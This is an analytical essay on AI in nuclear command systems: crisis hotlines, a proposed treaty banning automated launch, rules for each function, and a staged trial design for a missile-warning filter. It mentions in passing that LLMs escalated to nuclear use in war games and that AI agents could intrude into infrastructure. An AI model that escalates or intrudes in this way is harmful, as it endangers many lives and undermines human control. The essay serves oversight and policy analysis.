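Confidence-building measures don't depend on inspection, and rivals have used them for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. According to War on the Rocks, Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Neither war spread to the superpowers, but nobody can say how much the hotline contributed to that. Even with the hotline, the United States raised the alert level of its forces, including nuclear ones, in October 1973.

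In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to reduce the risk of maritime crises. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each country. The centers' role expanded in 2013 to cover crises involving information technology, including cyberattacks. This is a useful precedent for AI because it shows that governments can adapt an existing channel to a new technology without creating another institution.

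A hotline can clear up a misunderstanding, but it can't make a government stop something it is doing on purpose. This limit showed on 31 October 2016, when President Obama used the channel to warn Putin about cyber-enabled interference in the US election.

Even an honest notification can fail. Norway told Russia in advance about the research rocket that set off Russia's warning system in 1995, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. A channel between governments is of little help unless its messages reach the warning crews in time for them to use them.

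The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu on a more basic problem with the new US-Chinese channel. He asks whether the text defines an "incident" and "who sits at each end". A stolen model and a false missile warning would need very different officials to handle them. The article also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who writes that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way.

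This danger may already have arisen. According to War on the Rocks, a mistaken intelligence report produced by AI almost led to war with China in spring 2026, while US forces were fighting Iran. A call between Washington and Beijing would be an easy way to check such a report, but the side receiving a denial would still have to decide whether to believe it.

A call to explain that an intrusion was an accident helps only if an attacker would be less likely to make it. Suppose a government thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If a rival would always call after an accident but only half the time after an attack, the call raises the chance of an accident from 50 to about 67 percent. If the rival would always call in both cases, the chance stays at 50 percent. The caller would be more convincing if it also did something an attacker would avoid, such as shutting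 down the AI agents or returning bombers to their normal state.

Agreements to share military information in advance have a mixed record. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 began a European process that led to the Vienna Document, last updated in 2011, under which states exchange information about their armed forces. A War on the Rocks commentary suggests that departures from agreed behaviour can provide early warning of trouble. But when Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing this information, it had already launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The commentary also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

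The most useful voluntary steps on AI in nuclear command are probably mundane. Governments could notify each other of exercises that might confuse warning software, agree on which AI failures to report, and describe how they test systems before use. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Either side could benefit from the other's testing methods even without knowing whether the other applies them, because fewer false alarms in China would also make the United States safer.

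### The case for binding limits

A government can abandon a voluntary pledge whenever it wants. The United States changed its vote on the general military AI resolution within a year. A treaty would be harder to abandon, and it could require each state to put the rule into its own law, as Schwartz and Horowitz propose. Negotiators would also have to settle questions that the current statements leave open, such as whether a leader who switches on an automatic system has exercised control.

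States can agree to a treaty they cannot fully verify. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but gives no state the right to inspect another's satellites. Governments accepted this partly because weapons in orbit offered little that missiles on the ground did not. Automated launch may likewise add little for a state that always has submarines at sea, since that state could retaliate without it.

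China's usual objection to nuclear treaties would also have less force against a ban on automated launch. China rejects three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, but this ban would not limit the number of weapons. India has said it is ready to turn its no-first-use pledge into a multilateral legal arrangement, so at least one nuclear-armed state outside the NPT accepts binding rules in principle.

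The opponents' best argument is that a treaty would fail to restrain the states most likely to automate launch. A government with secure forces has little reason to automate launch and would probably comply anyway. One that feared losing its leaders and weapons in a first strike would have a strong motive to cheat and a good chance of avoiding detection. Its rivals might then be less prepared than if they had never trusted the treaty. A ban could still be useful, but military planners shouldn't conclude from a rival's signature that it has no automated system.

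Definitions would also cause trouble. Negotiators can describe a machine that launches without human authorisation fairly clearly, but "AI that informs a decision" could include a weather forecast, a radar filter or an LLM's summary of foreign news. A strict limit on all of them might block software that reduces false alarms, while a limit with many exceptions would be easy to evade. AI is also changing so quickly that terms written in 2026 might not fit the systems of 2030. War on the Rocks adds that great powers are reluctant to restrict a technology before they know how large its military advantages will be.

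The politics are unfavourable as well. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reports that Trump vowed at the APEC summit to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. His opposition need not rule out a deal with China alone, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

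On balance, the case for a binding ban on automated launch is reasonably good, but the case for banning AI that informs decisions is poor. A launch ban would be close to what seven states already say, and a state with secure forces would give up little. The ban would have to cover the execution of a launch order as well as the decision, because otherwise a leader could comply by switching on an automated launch system in advance.

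A much smaller step may be possible sooner. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put their Shenzhen understanding in writing and state that it covers nuclear weapons.

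## Matching rules to the evidence

A treaty against automated launch would still leave each government to decide what AI may do elsewhere in its nuclear forces. A single rule for all those uses would make little sense, because engineers can check a forecast that a pump will fail within weeks, but nobody has ever been able to check a machine's warning that a large nuclear attack is under way.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky: mistakes do little harm, companies already do something similar, people have time to review the output, testers can compare the output with a known right answer, the rest of the system works without the AI, and someone can prevent the worst consequences if the AI fails. Lin says these conditions don't fit on a single scale, but that a use makes more sense the more of them it meets.

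Counting the conditions a system meets can mislead. An LLM adviser that recommends strike options to a president meets perhaps two, because companies sell similar advisers and a president could manage without one. A filter for missile-warning data fully meets one, because crews can work without it. It partly meets two others, because crews can check its output against other sensors and testers know the right answer for past launches, though not for attacks. The totals are about equal, but testers can measure many of the filter's errors in advance and hardly any of the adviser's. The rules below therefore depend mostly on whether an error is reversible and whether anyone can know the right answer.

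### A rule for each function

| Function | Evidence | Cost of wrongly allowing AI | Cost of wrongly barring it | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch authorisation | History and theory: strong that an error is irreversible, weak on how often one would occur | A nuclear strike that no leader ordered | Small for a state with survivable forces, larger for one that fears losing them all | Prohibit |
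| Attack assessment | False-alarm records and experiments on people: strong that both machines and reviewers err, weak on AI's error rate | Crews report a false attack or miss a real one | False alarms that better software would have caught | Allow after stated tests, with separate sensors |
| Option generation | LLM simulations: fairly good that advice is unstable, almost none on its quality | A leader with minutes to decide picks from a skewed list | Slower staff work and some overlooked options | Prohibit recommendations in a crisis; allow lookup tools after stated tests |
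| War planning | Experience with satellite images, and divided expert opinion: weak to moderate | A wrong target enters a plan that nobody has time to question later | Outdated plans and targets | Allow after stated tests, with human review in peacetime |
| Communications and cyber defence | Use on ordinary networks: fairly good there, weak for nuclear networks | Lost orders, or a new way in for attackers | Undetected intrusions and lost contact with forces | Allow after stated tests on non-nuclear networks |
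| Maintenance | Use on civil and military equipment: fairly good | Needless repairs, missed faults or leaked data | Avoidable breakdowns and handling errors | Allow under ordinary controls |

People who disagree about much else agree on launch authorisation. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use LLMs to study how conflicts escalate. But he thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

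It is less obvious where authorisation ends. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long of MIT writes that if a missile failed at launch, AI could quickly find another for the same target and work out which other target that would leave uncovered. Long thinks this might let a state keep fewer weapons, but he considers it risky to let AI redesign an attack in real time. The prohibition should cover such redesign, because the software would be carrying out an attack the president had not approved.

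Experts disagree about how risky it is to use AI in planning. Participants in a 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop rated planning among the higher-risk functions, partly because AI would need a great deal of reliable data about adversaries. Long considers it less risky. He notes that machine learning already helps with the initial processing of satellite images used for US targeting, and may prevent mistakes like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because planning includes both work that staff can review for months and "adaptive planning", which produces new options during a crisis. Adaptive planning is closer to option generation and should follow the same rule.

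Long adds that using AI to process images has not produced risky results. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would rarely hear about such results. Agahi warns against relying on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence, and cites the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. Whatever part software played in that strike, planners have good reason to check each target against recent original evidence.

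Long describes how option generation could move gradually from paper to machine advice. The president now has the Black Book, a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions. A tablet could show the same pages, then link them to databases, then offer information that the president seems to want but has not requested, and finally recommend courses of action with their pros and cons. Each step looks modest, so a rule needs a fixed line. A reasonable place to draw it is where software begins to choose what the president should consider. Testers can check whether a lookup tool found the right page, but they can't score a recommendation the same way.

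Tests should also cover the display. A paper from the 2025 workshop contrasts two alerts that the same observation could produce: a green box reading "missile fueling identified" and a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected".

A president can question human advisers about their reasons, and Congress has a say in appointing many of them. These checks are a reason to hold software to a higher standard, although it is fair to object that human advisers contradict themselves too. A national ban on machine recommendations in a crisis is much narrower than an international ban on all AI that informs decisions, and a government could lift it without renegotiating a treaty.

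The case for AI in communications is stronger. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, judged it relatively low-risk and probably stabilising, because a network that recovers quickly from an attack puts less pressure on leaders to escalate. They also warned that the software gives attackers something new to subvert, and advised learning first from military networks where failure is less dangerous. Their technical survey is five years old, but the advice is still sound.

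Long classifies routine cryptographic key updates as maintenance and thinks AI agents could handle them. That seems too lenient, because crews use these keys to authenticate orders, and one faulty update could block a valid order to many weapons at once. Key updates should follow the stricter rule for communications.

### The dispute over precaution

In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the association's head, Daryl Kimball, argues that human control over launch is necessary but insufficient. He worries that commanders under pressure will receive AI-generated lists of options that omit more creative solutions. He proposes a binding commitment and technical talks on "firebreaks", automated barriers that would stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Firebreaks could restrain an AI agent, but they would do little about a false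 report that a human believes.

In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Kimball says a growing body of research "strongly suggests" that unconstrained use of AI in nuclear operations would increase the risk of war. Research supports some of the dangers he names, such as over-reliance on machines, but nobody has measured the net effect. The claim is also easier to accept because it is limited to "unconstrained" use, which hardly anyone in this debate proposes.

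Precaution makes sense whether or not that claim is true, because a government can relax a limit that proves too strict but can't undo a launch. Suppose, with invented figures, that the present chance of an accidental launch is one in 1,000 a year. New software has a 90 percent chance of halving that risk and a 10 percent chance of raising it tenfold without anyone noticing. Weighted by probability, the good outcome removes 0.45 launches per 1,000 years and the bad one adds 0.9, so the government should refuse the software even though it is nine times as likely to help as to harm.

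Testing can reverse this answer. If tests would catch four out of five harmful versions and never reject a good one, the expected harm falls from 0.9 to 0.18, well below the benefit. The tests need to catch only slightly more than half of the harmful versions for the software to be worth having. Much of the dispute about AI in missile warning is therefore about how good the tests are.

Critics of blanket limits point out that the existing system isn't safe either. Hays describes American NC3 as partly analogue and designed in the Cold War, before China and Russia developed their current anti-satellite weapons. According to War on the Rocks, well-designed AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient. Long thinks the risk of a false alarm caused by AI is "likely modest" compared with that of the current semi-automated process. If he is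 right, waiting for proof means keeping the worse system longer. In the example above, delaying a good version would add 0.5 expected launches per 1,000 years.

A government can replace an old radio or add a satellite without using machine learning, so a limit on AI leaves ageing equipment in place only where the replacement depends on AI. The 2025 workshop found that much of the American system is too old to run AI soon, so a few years of testing would have less of a downside than it seems. Long's estimate is an expert's judgement without published error rates behind it, and it covers how often false alarms would happen but not how convincing they would be.

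The promised gain in decision time is also uncertain. Workshop participants warned that rapid AI analysis might push leaders to decide faster, which would use up the time it saved. At the Federation's 2026 roundtable, a panellist argued that slow human channels, such as diplomacy, can help calm a crisis.

Critics also object that some limits would rest on artificial tests. This is a good argument against banning a radar filter on the grounds that LLMs used nuclear weapons in games that rewarded escalation. But a developer's simulated missile attacks are artificial too, so anyone who rejects such tests as a reason to limit a system should be just as reluctant to accept them as a reason to approve one. Trials on live data, in which the software can't affect anything, can provide better evidence with little risk.

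### The Federation of American Scientists' framework

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a standard risk-assessment framework to fill the gap in American guidance that the 2025 workshop identified. STRATCOM, the Pentagon's policy officials, its research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration would write the framework together. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it.

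Oversight would include tests for invented information, over-reliance and resistance to attack. It would be strictest where a failure could affect escalation or deterrence. Using AI to model how warheads age would need less oversight, although a poorly secured model could still leak weapons data.

The memo also proposes adding DARPA and the digital office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, where defence and energy officials approve requirements for the arsenal. This is useful because fixing a requirement is easier than fixing a finished system. The proposed division of labour is weaker, because STRATCOM would help to write the tests, apply them and use the software that passed. Its commander said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission, and an organisation that didn't need the software would be a better judge. The memo also sets no pass marks, and it discusses generative AI more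 than the classifiers that missile warning would probably use first.

The 2026 roundtable, attended by more than 60 people, filled in some of these gaps. Participants described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a general certificate of quality would be little guide to how well a model would perform in a particular nuclear use. The resulting Federation of American Scientists report recommends separate tests for each use, covering false alarms, hostile manipulation, gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, and the performance of crews and software together.

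It also recommends firebreaks against "function creep", the gradual spread of a tool from support work into decisions. A tool would need a new review, tests and authorisation before each such move. Otherwise, a program that summarises maintenance reports could end up summarising warnings without anyone deciding that it should.

The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (2024) relies more on governments' own judgement. It combines guidelines, training and unilateral pledges with a checklist of open-ended questions. One advantage is that a government that would never share test results might still use the checklist. But the checklist can't replace tests with pass marks, because no system can fail an open-ended question.

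### Trying out an early-warning filter

A staged trial would be most useful in missile warning, because the possible benefit is large and testers can measure at least part of the performance. Suppose a developer offers a machine-learning filter that separates missiles from false tracks. For the first two years, the filter would receive a copy of the live sensor data over a one-way link and send its conclusions only to the testers, while crews continued to use the existing system. The testers could also run an improved conventional filter on the same data to see whether AI was needed.

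The live data would mostly test for false alarms. In 1979 and 1980, American command centers held at least 1,500 routine conferences a year on launches and other detections. If the rate is similar today, two years would provide at least 3,000 real events. If the filter never mistook a harmless event for an attack in that time, testers could be 95 percent confident that its false-alarm rate was below 1 in 1,000.

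Testers would also replay reconstructions of past false alarms, such as those caused by moon echoes in 1960, sunlit clouds in 1983 and a Norwegian rocket in 1995. They would have to convert these to the format of modern sensors. They could make hundreds of variations of each, but 300 variations of the 1960 moonrise wouldn't count as 300 independent false alarms.

Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains everything the sensors would show in one. Whether he is right depends on where the AI gets its data. The satellites and radars detected nothing that day, and the false data appeared only in NORAD's computers. An AI connected directly to the sensors would have found no attack, while one that read the computers' output would probably have reported one. Testers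 should therefore insert the same false data at several points in the warning chain.

A separate organisation would write the simulated attacks in secret and include small attacks, unfamiliar trajectories, decoys, jamming and the loss of a satellite. Hruby and Miller note that developers may need simulated data even for the launch of a new or rarely tested missile. The developer and this organisation should therefore use different simulators.

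Before the trial begins, the government would publish, or at least give to Congress, a list of the results that would change the filter's status. The thresholds here are invented to illustrate the format.

| Measure | Widen use | Hold | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| False missile tracks on live data, compared with the existing system | Fewer than half as many | Between half as many and the same number | More |
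| Simulated attacks missed, out of 3,000 | None | One or two | Three or more |
| Replayed false attacks that crews report as real, in separate exercises with the filter | Fewer than without it | No clear difference | More than without it |

The worst of the three results would determine whether to widen the filter's role, hold it or withdraw it. Widening would first mean showing crews the filter's assessment beside the raw satellite and radar readings, and later letting it rank detections by urgency. The filter would never have permission to delete an alarm. A hold would keep it at its current stage, and withdrawal would disconnect it. After any significant update, the filter would go back to running without showing crews its assessments.

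These thresholds would sometimes lead to the wrong decision. If misses occur independently, a filter that misses one simulated attack in 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance of missing none in 3,000 and passing the second test. It has a 58 percent chance of missing three or more. A much better filter, which misses one in 10,000, would still fail to pass outright about a quarter of the time. A government that found this too strict could run more simulations, which takes few resources when only software is being tested.

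Deciding in advance which results would count as a pass makes it harder for officials to explain away a failure after spending years and a lot of money. It also commits sceptics to accepting wider use if the filter passes.

### What the trial can't show about a real attack

The trial would include no real attack, so it could measure the filter's false-alarm rate on live data but its detection rate only in simulation. An enemy planning a first strike might blind satellites, feed false data to sensors and exploit weaknesses that the scenario writers never considered.

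This matters most when the filter reports nothing. Suppose the chance of an attack during a crisis is one in 1,000. If the filter would detect 99.9 percent of real attacks, the absence of a warning lowers that chance to about one in a million. If it would detect only half, the chance falls only to one in 2,000. An officer who trusted a simulated detection rate of 99.9 percent when the true rate was 50 percent would underestimate the danger by a factor of 500. This is why the filter should never be able to cancel an alarm from another sensor, however well it scores.

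The hidden phase also can't show how crews would change once they had the filter. They might check the raw data less, or lose the skill to read it, as participants in the 2025 workshop feared. Regular shifts without the filter would preserve some of that skill and show whether it was declining. Even exercises with the filter wouldn't show how crews or a president would behave if they believed millions of people were about to die.

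### Prescribing a design or measuring a result

The trial's limits on false tracks and missed attacks are performance-based rules. Its requirements to keep separate sensors and never delete an alarm are prescriptive, so they apply regardless of how well the system scores.

In War on the Rocks, advocates of a numerical limit on launch risk urge states to go beyond "mere prescriptive commitments" to human oversight. They are right that present commitments are too easy to satisfy, but the fault is in their vague wording more than in prescription itself. Lin imagines a fully automated chain from the sensors to a confident recommendation on the leader's desk. A human is technically in the loop but sees only the machine's output. A more specific prescriptive rule could prevent this by guaranteeing the leader's advisers a source of information that the AI hasn't processed.

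Prescriptive rules can lock in old technology. For example, a law that named infrared satellites and ground radars might exclude a better sensor in ten years. It would be wiser to require two sources that share no sensors, software or training data.

Performance-based rules avoid this problem, but they need failures that testers can count and records that someone outside the programme can see. Both are scarce in NC3. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a study of STRATCOM's instruction on operational testing, finds that performance figures are classified and that the instruction has no measure of AI reliability. It also argues that the current methods may overstate how well NC3 would work in a war, which could make a president readier to use nuclear weapons. The effect on a president is speculative, but the possibility of inflated scores is a good reason to let cleared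 outsiders examine the data.

Only a prescriptive rule makes sense for launch authorisation, because no feasible test could show that the risk was low enough. Communications need both prescriptive and performance-based rules. Testers can measure how many messages arrive on time under jamming, while a prescriptive rule should forbid the software from writing or altering an order, or dropping anyone from a conference. Testers can also measure how often planning software mislabels an image, but a person should still check each target. Maintenance needs little beyond ordinary performance measures, such as the number of breakdowns avoided.

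*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a set of essays in the *Texas National Security Review*, suggests that AI's effect on stability may change as people gain knowledge and experience. Rules for the other functions should therefore also state what would change them. For example, a rule could automatically suspend routing software if it misrouted one launch order in an exercise. The stricter communications rule could apply to a maintenance tool as soon as the tool gained access to cryptographic keys. A government could reconsider its ban on crisis recommendations if an LLM passed two tests. Its advice would have to stay the same when testers reworded the question, and a large panel of experts, unaware of the source, would have to rate that advice at least as highly as advice from human staff. Passing both tests would justify only a trial in exercises.

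A change in nuclear forces could also justify a different rule. Lin points out that a state without vulnerable silo-based missiles would not need to launch on warning. A mistake by a warning filter would then be less likely to end in a launch, so the state could reasonably accept a filter with a shorter track record.
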